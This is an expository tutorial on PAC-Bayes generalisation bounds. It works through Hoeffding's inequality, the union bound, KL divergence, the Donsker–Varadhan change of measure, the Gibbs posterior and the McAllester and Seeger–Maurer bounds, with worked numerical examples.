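# PAC-Bayes bounds of Catoni, Germain and Rivasplata: guarantees for the average hypothesis and for a single draw

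## The learning problem and the quantities in a PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound is a result in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how learned predictors perform on new data. It puts an upper limit on the error of a randomised predictor. The limit depends on the predictor's error on its training data and on the distance between two probability distributions over candidate predictors, one fixed before the data arrive and one chosen afterwards. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase that goes back to work by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1984, and it means here that the limit holds except with a small probability that the user sets. "Bayes" refers to the two distributions, which are called the prior and the posterior, as in Bayesian statistics.

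### True error and training error

The data are a sample S of n examples. Each example pairs an input with its correct label, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it. The examples are independent and come from the same unknown distribution. A hypothesis h is a rule that assigns a label to each input, for instance a decision tree or a neural network with particular weights. A loss function gives each prediction a score between 0 and 1. In classification, the usual loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer.

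The true error R(h), or risk, is the expected loss of h on a new example from the same distribution. The training error r(h) is the average loss of h on the n examples in S. A classifier that mislabels 200 of 1,000 training examples has r(h) = 0.2. We cannot compute R(h) because the distribution is unknown, so a bound has to limit R(h) using r(h).

Any such limit can fail if the sample is unrepresentative. The confidence parameter δ caps the probability of failure, so with δ = 0.05 the bound fails on at most one sample in twenty. Shawe-Taylor (2021), in *An Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory and PAC-Bayesian Analysis*, describes δ as the probability of being misled by the training set, and points out that a statement about average behaviour over many samples would not be enough because the learner has only one.

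### A bound for one fixed hypothesis

Suppose someone picks h before looking at the sample. Then r(h) is an average of n independent numbers, each with expectation R(h), and Hoeffding's inequality applies. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where log is the natural logarithm. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 the added margin is 0.039.

The proof is short, and PAC-Bayes proofs reuse its pattern. It needs one general fact.

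*Markov's inequality:* if Y is never negative, then Y ≤ E[Y]/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, applies this to an exponential of the gap, Y = exp(tn(R(h) − r(h))), for some positive number t. Hoeffding's lemma limits the average of Y over samples to exp(nt²/8). Markov's inequality and a logarithm then give

R(h) − r(h) ≤ t/8 + log(1/δ)/(tn),

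and the best choice of t produces the square root above.

Hoeffding's margin is not the smallest possible because it does not account for an error rate near 0 fluctuating less than one near 0.5. For n = 1,000, r(h) = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, uses the exact exponential average for a coin flip to obtain R(h) ≤ 0.2402, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.248.

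### Why the bound fails for a hypothesis chosen from the data

A learning algorithm uses the sample to choose h from many hypotheses. Because it favors hypotheses that do well on the sample, the training error of the chosen h tends to be lower than its true error.

To calculate the effect in an extreme case, suppose the correct labels are tosses of a fair coin, so that every hypothesis has a true error of exactly 0.5. Take 1,024 hypotheses, each of which assigns its own labels by independent coin tosses, and a sample of ten examples with different inputs. Any one of these hypotheses has an expected training error of 0.5. Hoeffding's margin for n = 10 and δ = 0.05 is 0.387, so the bound is false only when the training error is 0 or 0.1, meaning at most one mistake on the sample. For any one hypothesis, the probability of this is 11/1,024, or about 1.1%, well within the 5% that δ allows.

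Now suppose the learner chooses the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes. On average, 11 of the 1,024 hypotheses make at most one mistake by luck, and the probability that at least one does is above 99.99%. In that case the learner reports a training error of at most 0.1, and Hoeffding's formula gives a limit of at most 0.487 on the true error, which is still 0.5. The bound therefore fails almost every time, although it was meant to fail at most one time in twenty.

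Hoeffding's inequality holds for each fixed hypothesis. But, as Catoni explains, a chosen hypothesis depends on the sample, so its true error is no longer the expectation of its training error, and its training error is no longer an average of independent terms.

### The union bound, and weights on hypotheses

The older remedy is to prove a bound that holds for every hypothesis at once, so that the learner may choose freely. With M hypotheses, one can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each with failure probability δ/M. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the total probability of failure is at most δ. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the set satisfies

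R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( (log M + log(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Alquier describes log M as the term the bound adds for having to learn which of the M predictors is best. In the coin-tossing example, it raises the margin from 0.387 to 0.70. The bound is then true again but useless, as it should be with ten examples and nothing to learn. With 1,000 examples, the same 1,024 hypotheses need a margin of only 0.070, and a million hypotheses need 0.092. Because the margin depends on M only through log M, a large set of hypotheses adds little to it as long as log M is small compared with n.

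Nothing forces the user to split δ equally. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, presents the unequal split as perhaps the simplest PAC-Bayesian theorem. Give each hypothesis a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to 1, and allow it the failure probability δP(h). The failure probabilities still add up to δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ every h satisfies

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

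Equal weights of 1/M give the log M term again. With unequal weights, a hypothesis that the user expected to do well gets a tighter bound. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.043 for a weight of one half and 0.092 for a weight of one in a million. The user must set the weights before seeing the sample. Otherwise, the user could put weight 1 on whichever hypothesis did best on the sample, and the bound would no longer account for the search that found it.

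The weights P(h) already form a prior, but they don't work for a continuous set of hypotheses, such as all settings of a neural network's parameters. A smooth distribution over such a set gives each hypothesis probability zero, which makes log(1/P(h)) infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by bounding the error of a distribution over hypotheses.

### Prior, posterior and Gibbs predictor

The prior P is a probability distribution over hypotheses that the user fixes without looking at the sample. The posterior Q is any distribution over hypotheses chosen after seeing the sample. In *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020) write the posterior as Q_S to show that it depends on the sample S. They treat learning as a stochastic kernel, more familiarly called a learning rule, which is a fixed map from each possible sample S to a distribution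 Q_S.

A posterior Q makes predictions through the Gibbs predictor, which draws a fresh hypothesis from Q for every input and returns its answer. The predictor can therefore give two different answers to the same input, as Germain, Lacasse and colleagues note in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015). The predictor's true error is the average of R(h) under Q, and its training error is the average of r(h) under Q.

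Here is a small case with four hypotheses. In practice the last column would be unknown.

| Hypothesis | Prior P | Posterior Q | log(Q/P) | True error R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.03 | 0.10 |
| h₂ | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.92 | 0.20 |
| h₃ | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.92 | 0.30 |
| h₄ | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.92 | 0.40 |

The Gibbs predictor's true error is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.1 × (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.40) = 0.16.

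Any Q defines a Gibbs predictor, which is easy to confuse with the Gibbs posterior. The Gibbs posterior is the particular Q whose density relative to the prior is proportional to exp(−λ r(h)). It gives more weight than the prior does to hypotheses with low training error, and a larger λ concentrates it more sharply on them.

### KL divergence and binary kl

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. For a finite or countable set of hypotheses,

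KL(Q,P) = Σ Q(h) log( Q(h)/P(h) ),

and for a continuous set the density ratio dQ/dP takes the place of Q(h)/P(h). The quantity inside the sum, the log-density ratio, belongs to a single hypothesis and can be negative. KL(Q,P) is its average under Q. In the table this is 0.7 × 1.03 − 0.3 × 0.92, or about 0.45.

The average is never negative, and the proof takes one more general fact.

*Jensen's inequality:* if f is convex, then f(E[Y]) ≤ E[f(Y)].

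KL(Q,P) is the Q-average of −log(P(h)/Q(h)). Since −log is convex, KL(Q,P) is at least minus the logarithm of the Q-average of P(h)/Q(h). The Q-average of P(h)/Q(h) is at most 1, so KL(Q,P) is at least 0. It is 0 only when Q equals P.

KL divergence replaces the log(1/P(h)) term in the weighted union bound. If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis h, then KL(Q,P) is log(1/P(h)), which is log 4 = 1.39 in the example. Spreading Q out lowers the divergence. Suppose 1,000 out of a million equally weighted hypotheses fit the sample equally well. The KL divergence is log 1,000,000 = 13.8 if Q puts all its weight on one of them, but log 1,000 = 6.9 if Q is spread evenly over all 1,000. This is why McAllester could give a randomised choice of hypothesis a better guarantee than a deterministic one.

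For continuous sets of hypotheses, the divergence is often finite and easy to compute. Between two Gaussian distributions over weight vectors, both with unit variance in every direction, it is half the squared distance between their centres, so a posterior centred at distance 3 from the prior has KL(Q,P) = 4.5. The divergence is infinite when Q gives positive probability to a set of hypotheses to which P gives zero probability. This happens when Q puts all its probability on a single neural network, because a smooth prior gives any single network zero probability, so the posterior has to stay random.

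Binary kl, written in lower case, compares two error rates instead of two distributions over hypotheses. It is the KL divergence between two coin flips with success probabilities q and p:

kl(q,p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

Several bounds use kl in place of the plain difference between training and true error. A training error of 0.4 and a true error of 0.5 give kl(0.4, 0.5) = 0.020, while a training error of 0 and a true error of 0.1 give kl(0, 0.1) = 0.105. The difference is 0.1 in both cases, but the second kl is about five times as large, reflecting that a gap of that size is much less likely to arise by chance when errors are rare.

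### How the prior and posterior differ from Bayesian ones

In Bayesian statistics, Bayes' rule determines the posterior from the prior and a statistical model of the data, and a poor prior or a wrong model can lead to wrong conclusions. PAC-Bayes bounds hold for any prior, any posterior and any data distribution, although the usual versions require independent examples. Rivasplata and colleagues describe the PAC-Bayes prior as an analytical device that the learning algorithm may never use. *A (condensed) primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning* (Guedj, 2021) compares the two approaches.

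A user can therefore train a network by any method, place a Gaussian around the resulting weights, and use that as the posterior. The bound still holds if the prior is badly chosen, but KL(Q,P) is then large and the limit is too high to be useful. Domain knowledge helps because a prior that gives high probability to hypotheses that turn out to fit well yields a low limit.

### Origins

*A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) gave the first guarantee of this mixed kind. According to Shawe-Taylor's later summary in *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, it bounded the error through the volume of a sphere that fits inside the version space, the set of hypotheses that make no mistakes on the sample. David McAllester of AT&T Labs followed with a 1998 conference paper, whose journal version is *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999). It contained the weighted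 union bound and a first result for random choice, limited to posteriors that restrict the prior to a subset of hypotheses and rescale it. His *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999) extended the guarantee to arbitrary posteriors, with KL(Q,P) as the penalty.

Catoni replaced the looser approximations in such arguments with the exact exponential average of a coin flip, and introduced a parameter λ that sets the balance between training error and KL divergence. Germain and colleagues, building on a 2009 paper, derived the main earlier bounds from one general argument and extended the analysis to majority votes, in which the hypotheses vote with weights given by Q. Rivasplata and colleagues proved a basic inequality that allows the prior to depend on the data and covers both the average over the posterior and a single draw from it.

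### The two forms of the guarantee

The four-hypothesis table shows the difference between the average and a single draw. The Gibbs predictor, which draws a new hypothesis for each prediction, has a true error of 0.16. Someone who draws one hypothesis and keeps it has a 70% chance of getting one with a true error of 0.10 and a 10% chance of getting one with 0.40. Each situation has its own form of the bound, and both are proved with Markov's inequality.

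The expectation form bounds the true error of the Gibbs predictor, which is the true error averaged over the posterior. With high probability over the sample, this error is at most a value computed from the average training error under the posterior, the KL divergence between posterior and prior, the number of examples and δ. The proof adds a change of measure, which replaces an average under the posterior with one under the prior.

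The disintegrated, or single-draw, form applies to one hypothesis that is drawn from the posterior and then kept. With high probability over both the sample and the draw, its true error is at most a value computed from its training error, the log-density ratio at that hypothesis, the number of examples and δ.

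## Proving the bound on the average error

For a single hypothesis fixed in advance, the proof applied Markov's inequality to an exponential of the gap between true and training error. The expectation form needs the same step for a posterior Q that the learner picks after seeing the sample. Because Q depends on the sample, the proof averages the exponential under the prior P, where it can be calculated, and then converts the result into a statement about Q. This conversion introduces KL(Q,P) into the bound.

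E_Q[g] is the average of g(h) when h is drawn from Q, E_P[g] is the same average under P, and E_S is an average over samples.

### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

The conversion uses a formula with no data in it, only a prior and a function. For any bounded function g on the hypotheses,

log E_P[exp(g)] = sup over Q of ( E_Q[g] − KL(Q,P) ).

The supremum (sup) is the smallest number that no choice of Q exceeds. Here some Q reaches it, so it is the maximum. Putting more of Q's weight where g is large raises E_Q[g], but it also moves Q away from P, which raises KL(Q,P). The best Q balances these two effects.

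Kullback gave the formula for finite sets as an exercise in 1959. It is named after the probabilists Donsker and Varadhan, who published the general version in the 1970s, and Zellner rediscovered it in statistics in 1988, according to the history in *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025).

Catoni obtains it from an exact identity. Let P_g be the distribution whose density relative to P is exp(g(h)) / E_P[exp(g)]. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any Q with finite KL(Q,P), the definition of P_g gives

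log dQ/dP_g = log dQ/dP − g(h) + log E_P[exp(g)].

Averaging both sides under Q turns the two log-density ratios into KL divergences, and rearranging gives

log E_P[exp(g)] = E_Q[g] − KL(Q,P) + KL(Q,P_g).

The left side does not depend on Q. The last term on the right is never negative, and it is 0 only when Q = P_g. So E_Q[g] − KL(Q,P) is at most the left side, with equality only when Q = P_g. This proves the formula and shows that the maximiser is P_g, whose density relative to the prior is proportional to exp(g). If a posterior Q has infinite KL(Q,P), the difference is minus infinity, so Q cannot be the maximiser.

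Take two hypotheses with prior P = (1/2, 1/2), and let g be 0 on the first and 2 on the second. The left side is log((1 + e²)/2) = 1.434. Here are four choices of Q:

| Q | E_Q[g] | KL(Q,P) | E_Q[g] − KL(Q,P) | KL(Q,P_g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 2.127 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.434 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0.693 | 1.307 | 0.127 |
| (0.119, 0.881) | 1.762 | 0.328 | 1.434 | 0 |

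In every row the last two columns add up to 1.434, as the identity requires. The point mass on the second hypothesis has the largest average of g, but it isn't the best choice, because moving 11.9% of the weight to the first hypothesis lowers the average by 0.238 and the divergence by 0.365, a net gain of 0.127.

PAC-Bayes proofs mostly need only one direction of the formula, the change of measure inequality: for every Q,

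E_Q[g] ≤ KL(Q,P) + log E_P[exp(g)].

Germain and colleagues prove this direction in their 2015 paper using Jensen's inequality. They write g as the logarithm of (Q/P) × (P/Q) × exp(g), split off the first factor, whose average logarithm is KL(Q,P), and move the average over the other two factors inside the logarithm. Their proof is shorter, but Catoni's identity also gives the exact gap between the two sides of the inequality, KL(Q,P_g). *Information from coincidences* (2026) also derives the formula from an exact equality, and uses the term the inequality drops to explain why regret, a learner's extra loss compared with the best available choice, is usually far below its worst-case bound.

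Catoni states the identity for bounded g. The inequality also holds for unbounded g if E_P[exp(g)] is finite, and *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses it for unbounded g.

### Bringing in the sample

Let φ(h,S) be a function that measures the gap between the true and training error of h on the sample S. A simple choice is φ(h,S) = λ(R(h) − r(h)), with a positive number λ fixed in advance. For any given sample, put g(h) = φ(h,S) in the change of measure inequality. Then every Q satisfies

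E_Q[φ(h,S)] ≤ KL(Q,P) + log M(S), where M(S) = E_P[exp(φ(h,S))].

So far there is no probability of failure, since this holds for each sample with certainty. But nobody can compute M(S), because φ contains the unknown true errors. M(S) is a non-negative number that varies from sample to sample, which is all that Markov's inequality asks for. Let ξ be its average over samples, E_S[M(S)], which the PAC-Bayes literature calls the exponential moment. With probability at least 1 − δ, M(S) is at most ξ/δ, and therefore every Q satisfies

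E_Q[φ(h,S)] ≤ KL(Q,P) + log(ξ/δ).

### Swapping the two averages

To use this inequality we need a number to put in place of ξ. As it stands, ξ averages first over hypotheses on one sample and then over samples. The gaps of different hypotheses on the same sample depend on one another, so M(S) is hard to analyse directly. Taking the averages in the other order avoids the problem:

ξ = E_S[ E_P[exp(φ(h,S))] ] = E_P[ E_S[exp(φ(h,S))] ].

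Fubini's theorem permits the swap because an exponential is never negative. The inner average now concerns one hypothesis, fixed before the sample arrives, which is the case that Hoeffding's lemma handles. For φ = λ(R(h) − r(h)), the lemma limits the inner average to exp(λ²/(8n)), whatever h is. The average of this limit under P is the same number, so ξ ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)). Substituting it and dividing by λ gives a first complete PAC-Bayes bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

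E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[r] + λ/(8n) + ( KL(Q,P) + log(1/δ) ) / λ.

Alquier opens his tutorial's treatment of PAC-Bayes with this bound and credits it to an early preprint by Catoni.

Swapping the two averages is the only step that uses the fixed prior. If P changed with the sample, the weights in the inner average would change too, so there would be no single distribution over hypotheses to move outside. Rivasplata and colleagues point out that the change of measure and Markov's inequality also work for a prior that depends on S. The assumptions of bounded losses and independent examples also matter only for bounding ξ.

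For a finite set of hypotheses, the bound is as tight as the union bound. If P gives M hypotheses equal weight and Q puts all its weight on one of them, then KL(Q,P) = log M. The best λ is then √(8n log(M/δ)), which the user can compute before seeing any data, and the margin becomes √(log(M/δ)/(2n)), as before.

The bound is tighter when the posterior is spread out. In the earlier example, 1,000 of a million equally weighted hypotheses fit the sample equally well. With n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and λ = 281, the bound on the gap between true and training error is 0.095 if the posterior is concentrated on one of the 1,000 and 0.070 if it is spread evenly over all 1,000.

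About 0.011 of each margin comes from log(1/δ)/λ, which is the cost of Markov's inequality. Catoni also studies what happens without that step. For a learning rule that turns S into Q_S, Jensen's inequality gives

E_S[ E_{Q_S}[φ(h,S)] ] ≤ E_S[ KL(Q_S,P) ] + log ξ,

which has no δ in it. This version holds only on average over samples, however, and a learner has a single sample. Catoni calls it "a hazardous business" to select an estimator this way, since two random quantities can have averages in one order and still come out in the opposite order most of the time.

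### Why the bound holds for every posterior at once

In the coin-tossing example, Hoeffding's bound failed on different samples for different hypotheses, so on almost every sample it failed for some hypothesis that the learner could find.

In the PAC-Bayes proof, a sample S is bad if M(S) > ξ/δ, which happens with probability at most δ. M(S) is an average under the prior and does not contain the posterior Q, so the choice of Q does not affect whether a sample is bad. If the sample is not bad, the inequality holds for every Q, including one the user picks after seeing the data, the bound, or both.

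Catoni makes the same point with the expectation

E_S[ exp( sup over Q of { E_Q[φ(h,S)] − KL(Q,P) } ) ] = ξ,

and stresses that the supremum sits inside the average over samples. The worst posterior may therefore be a different one for each sample. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, the supremum is exactly log M(S), so allowing the worst Q on every sample costs nothing extra.

The bound holds with the same δ even if an adversary who knows the true error of every hypothesis looks at the sample and then picks the worst Q for the bound. That Q is the maximiser in the formula. Its density relative to the prior is proportional to exp(φ(h,S)), so it favors hypotheses whose training error most understates their true error. No real learner could compute this posterior.

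A user may therefore train a network in ten different ways, evaluate the right-hand side for each posterior, and report the lowest value without correcting δ. The user may also train by minimising the right-hand side directly. But choosing P, φ or δ after seeing the data would require a new argument, because they determine which samples are good. The same goes for λ, which is part of φ, although one can list several values of λ beforehand and split δ among them.

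Rivasplata and colleagues prefer to state the result for one learning rule at a time. They grant that the usual wording, "for all Q", seems to have the advantage of covering every distribution, but object that it hides how the posterior depends on the data. Their version is less restrictive than it may sound, because a single rule can describe a whole family of Gaussians with parameters learned from the sample. "Train in ten ways and keep the lowest bound" is also a single rule if the user settles on it in advance. The version for all posteriors also covers a user who hasn't fixed a procedure in advance.

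### The general theorem

Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2009) turn this argument into a general theorem in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers*. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) restate the theorem for an arbitrary φ in *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote*, which is the form proved above.

*General theorem:* fix a prior P, a measurable function φ and a δ between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every posterior Q satisfies

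E_Q[φ(h,S)] ≤ KL(Q,P) + log(ξ/δ), where ξ = E_S[ E_P[exp(φ(h,S))] ].

The 2009 original uses a gap function Δ(q,p) to compare a training error q with a true error p, where Δ must be convex in the pair (q,p). This corresponds to φ(h,S) = nΔ(r(h), R(h)).

*Version with a convex gap function:* with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every posterior Q satisfies

Δ( E_Q[r], E_Q[R] ) ≤ (1/n) [ KL(Q,P) + log(ξ/δ) ].

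Getting from the general theorem to this version takes one more use of Jensen's inequality. With φ = nΔ, the general theorem limits the average of the gaps, E_Q[Δ(r(h), R(h))]. But the Gibbs predictor's training error and true error are themselves averages, so what a user wants is the gap between the averages. Because Δ is convex,

Δ( E_Q[r], E_Q[R] ) ≤ E_Q[ Δ(r(h), R(h)) ],

and a limit on the right side is also a limit on the left.

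This step can loosen the bound. Suppose Q gives equal weight to two hypotheses with training errors 0.10 and 0.20 and true errors 0.12 and 0.28, and let Δ(q,p) = 2(q − p)². The values of Δ for the two hypotheses are 0.0008 and 0.0128, which average to 0.0068. The averaged errors are 0.15 and 0.20, and Δ(0.15, 0.20) is only 0.0050. If Δ is instead the difference p − q, which is linear, the two results are equal.

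The 2009 proof takes the steps in a different order. Germain and colleagues first apply Markov's inequality, then take logarithms and rewrite the prior average of exp(nΔ) as a posterior average by inserting the ratio P(h)/Q(h). They finish by applying Jensen's inequality twice, first to the logarithm and then to Δ. The first application serves the same purpose as the change of measure inequality, which became a separate lemma in the 2015 paper. Laviolette, a co-author, wrote out the argument line by line in a 2010 talk, *La théorie PAC-Bayes en apprentissage supervisé*, under the heading "A PAC-Bayes bound to rule them all!"

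The 2015 restatement extends the theorem from classification mistakes to any loss between 0 and 1. It also replaces the sample size n in front of Δ, both in φ and in the bound, with any positive number m′. The choice of m′ changes the weight of KL(Q,P) relative to log(ξ/δ), so a good choice can tighten the bound when the two terms differ greatly. Setting Δ(q,p) = p − q and m′ = λ gives the bound of the previous pages. Every other PAC-Bayes bound of this type comes from choosing a gap function and bounding its exponential moment.

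### The posterior that minimises the bound

Since the bound holds for every Q, the user can look for the Q that makes it smallest. In the bound with λ, the terms λ/(8n) and log(1/δ)/λ are the same for every posterior. That leaves

E_Q[r] + KL(Q,P)/λ,

the training error plus a penalty for moving away from the prior.

Catoni's identity solves this problem too. Put g(h) = −λ r(h), write Z for E_P[exp(−λ r)], and call the resulting distribution G, with density exp(−λ r(h))/Z relative to the prior. This G is the Gibbs posterior. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) writes the identity in the form

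λ E_Q[r] + KL(Q,P) = KL(Q,G) − log Z.

Z does not depend on Q, and KL(Q,G) is 0 only when Q equals G, so the Gibbs posterior G is the unique minimiser. The smallest value of E_Q[r] + KL(Q,P)/λ is −(log Z)/λ. For any other posterior, the bound is higher by KL(Q,G)/λ.

Germain and colleagues reach the same answer in 2009 with Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for minimising under a constraint, here that the probabilities add up to 1. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each Q(h) has to be the same constant, so

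λ r(h) + 1 + log( Q(h)/P(h) ) = constant,

and solving for Q(h) gives something proportional to P(h) exp(−λ r(h)). Their calculation is for Catoni's sharper bound. It has the same minimiser because, for fixed λ, its right-hand side increases with the same combination, λ E_Q[r] + KL(Q,P).

As an illustration, take four equally weighted hypotheses with training errors 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and let λ = 10.

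| Posterior | Weights | E_Q[r] | KL(Q,P) | E_Q[r] + KL(Q,P)/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prior itself | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Best hypothesis only | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.100 | 1.386 | 0.239 |
| Posterior of the earlier table | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.160 | 0.446 | 0.205 |
| Gibbs posterior | 0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 | 0.151 | 0.439 | 0.195 |

The earlier posterior gave the three weaker hypotheses equal weight. The Gibbs posterior gives more weight to those with lower training error, and it does better in both columns. With λ = 100, the penalty counts for a tenth as much, and the Gibbs posterior puts more than 99.99% of its weight on the best hypothesis.

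The name comes from statistical mechanics, where a Gibbs measure describes a system of particles with a given energy at a given temperature. Here the training error corresponds to the energy and λ to the inverse temperature, so a large λ means a low temperature, at which the system settles close to its lowest energy.

Ordinary Bayesian inference is a special case of the same minimisation. If r(h) is the average negative log-likelihood of the data and λ = n, then exp(−λ r(h)) is the likelihood and the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian posterior. But the negative log-likelihood is generally not confined to the range from 0 to 1, so the bound above does not automatically apply to it.

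### Simpler posteriors

With four hypotheses, Z is a sum of four terms. With a continuous set, it is an integral over all parameter settings, which usually nobody can compute exactly. A user can still sample approximately from the Gibbs posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves at random from one hypothesis to another until the visits follow the target distribution. Germain and colleagues object that the time this takes is unknown, so the user has no real control over the precision.

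Because the bound holds for every Q, the user can choose a more convenient posterior and keep the guarantee. A common approach is to search only among Gaussians. By the identity above, the Gaussian that minimises the bound is the one with the smallest KL(Q,G), and the restriction raises the minimum of the bound by KL(Q,G)/λ for that Q. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* describes the same equivalence for variational inference, which approximates a difficult posterior by the closest member of a simpler family.

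Germain and colleagues do this for linear classifiers, which label an input according to the sign of a weighted sum of its features. Their prior and posterior are Gaussians with unit variance, the prior centred at 0 and the posterior at a weight vector w, so KL(Q,P) is half the squared length of w. The quantity to minimise closely resembles the training objective of the support vector machine, a standard method for linear classification that adds the same squared-length term to a different loss. That loss is convex, so an optimiser can reliably find the minimum of the support vector machine's objective. The averaged training error is not convex and can have several local minima, so Germain and colleagues ran gradient descent from 10 random starting points for the smaller values of their parameter (λ/n in the notation here) and from 100 for the larger ones.

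Simple posteriors also help to analyse the Gibbs posterior. Its bound is the smallest over all Q, so the bound for any particular Q is a valid, if weaker, upper bound for the Gibbs posterior. Alquier uses this for hypotheses with d real parameters and a loss that changes by at most L times the distance between two parameter vectors. The prior is a Gaussian centred at 0 with standard deviation σ in each direction. The comparison posterior is a narrower Gaussian, centred at a parameter vector m, with standard deviation σ/√n.

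The narrow Gaussian stays close to m, so its average training error is at most r(m) + Lσ√(d/n). Its divergence from the prior is at most ‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2) log n, where ‖m‖ is the length of m. Narrowing the distribution thus costs about half of log n for each parameter, where a point mass would have cost infinitely much. If only vectors of length at most B are of interest, the user can fix the best λ in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the Gibbs posterior's true error exceeds the lowest training error among those vectors by at most

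Lσ√(d/n) + √( ( B²/(2σ²) + (d/2) log n + log(1/δ) ) / (2n) ).

For ten parameters, 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and L = σ = B = 1, this comes to 0.081.

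## Choosing how to measure the gap between training and true error

To use the general theorem, Δ( E_Q[r], E_Q[R] ) ≤ (KL(Q,P) + log(ξ/δ))/n, we must choose the convex gap function Δ and find a number to replace the exponential moment ξ.

If the gap function is steep, a small right side means the true error can be only slightly above the training error. But a steeper function also has a larger exponential moment, which raises the right side. The best-known PAC-Bayes bounds balance these two effects in different ways.

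| Bound | Gap function Δ(q,p) | Limit on ξ |
|---|---|---|
| McAllester type | 2(q − p)² | 2√n |
| Seeger, with Maurer's moment | kl(q,p) | 2√n |
| Catoni, for a fixed λ > 0 | −log( 1 − (1 − e^(−λ/n)) p ) − λq/n | 1 |

Rivasplata and colleagues list the same functions, but their λ counts per example, so Catoni's λ is n times theirs.

The numerical examples below use n = 1,000, KL(Q,P) = 5 and δ = 0.05 unless they state otherwise.

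### The squared difference

Take one hypothesis h, fixed before the sample arrives, and let D be the distance between R(h) and r(h). Applied in both directions, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that D is at least x to 2exp(−2nx²). For any positive c, the average of exp(cD²) is

1 + ∫ 2cx exp(cx²) Pr(D ≥ x) dx,

with x running from 0 upwards. If c = 2n − 1, the growth of exp(cx²) almost cancels the decay of the probability, and only a factor exp(−x²) remains. The integral is then at most 2(2n − 1), so the average is at most 4n − 1.

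The choice of 2n − 1 explains an oddity in the literature. Papers usually derive McAllester's bound from the gap function 2(q − p)², but Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, point out that McAllester's own proof needs (2n − 1)/n in place of the 2. As Rivasplata and colleagues state his 1999 result, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[r] + √( (KL(Q,P) + log((n + 2)/δ)) / (2n − 1) ).

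In the example, the margin above the training error is 0.086.

A later estimate of the moment gives a smaller margin. By Pinsker's inequality, 2(q − p)² ≤ kl(q,p), so the exponential moment of 2(q − p)² is at most that of the binary kl, which is at most 2√n, as shown in the next subsection. Germain and colleagues obtain this version of the bound.

*McAllester-type bound:* with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every posterior Q satisfies

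E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[r] + √( (KL(Q,P) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

The margin falls to 0.078. It is easy to read and compute, but it is the same whether the training error is 0.3 or 0.

### The binary kl

With the binary kl, the margin does depend on the training error. For classification, the exponential moment of kl has an exact formula. Let a fixed hypothesis have true error p, strictly between 0 and 1. The number of mistakes on the sample is k with probability C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) counts the ways of choosing which k examples go wrong. For that k,

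exp( n kl(k/n, p) ) = ( (k/n)/p )^k × ( (1 − k/n)/(1 − p) )^(n−k).

Multiplying the two expressions cancels every factor that contains p. The exponential moment is therefore

ξ(n) = Σ C(n,k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k), with k running from 0 to n.

The sum is the same for every hypothesis and every data distribution, so calculating it doesn't require knowing the true error. For n = 2, the three terms are 1, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 2.5.

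Each term is the probability of exactly k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability k/n. No term can exceed 1, so the sum is at most n + 1, the value in the original bound of Langford and Seeger. But most terms are far below 1, because a coin rarely lands heads exactly the expected number of times. Andreas Maurer showed in 2004 that the sum lies between √n and 2√n for all but the smallest samples, and Germain and colleagues checked the remaining cases by computer. For n = 1,000, the sum is about 40, compared with 63 for 2√n and 1,001 for n + 1.

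The calculation also covers losses between 0 and 1. Maurer proved that replacing each such loss with a random loss of 0 or 1 that has the same expectation never lowers the average of a convex function of the losses, so ξ(n) remains an upper bound.

*Seeger's bound with Maurer's moment:* with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every posterior Q satisfies

kl( E_Q[r], E_Q[R] ) ≤ (1/n) [ KL(Q,P) + log(2√n/δ) ].

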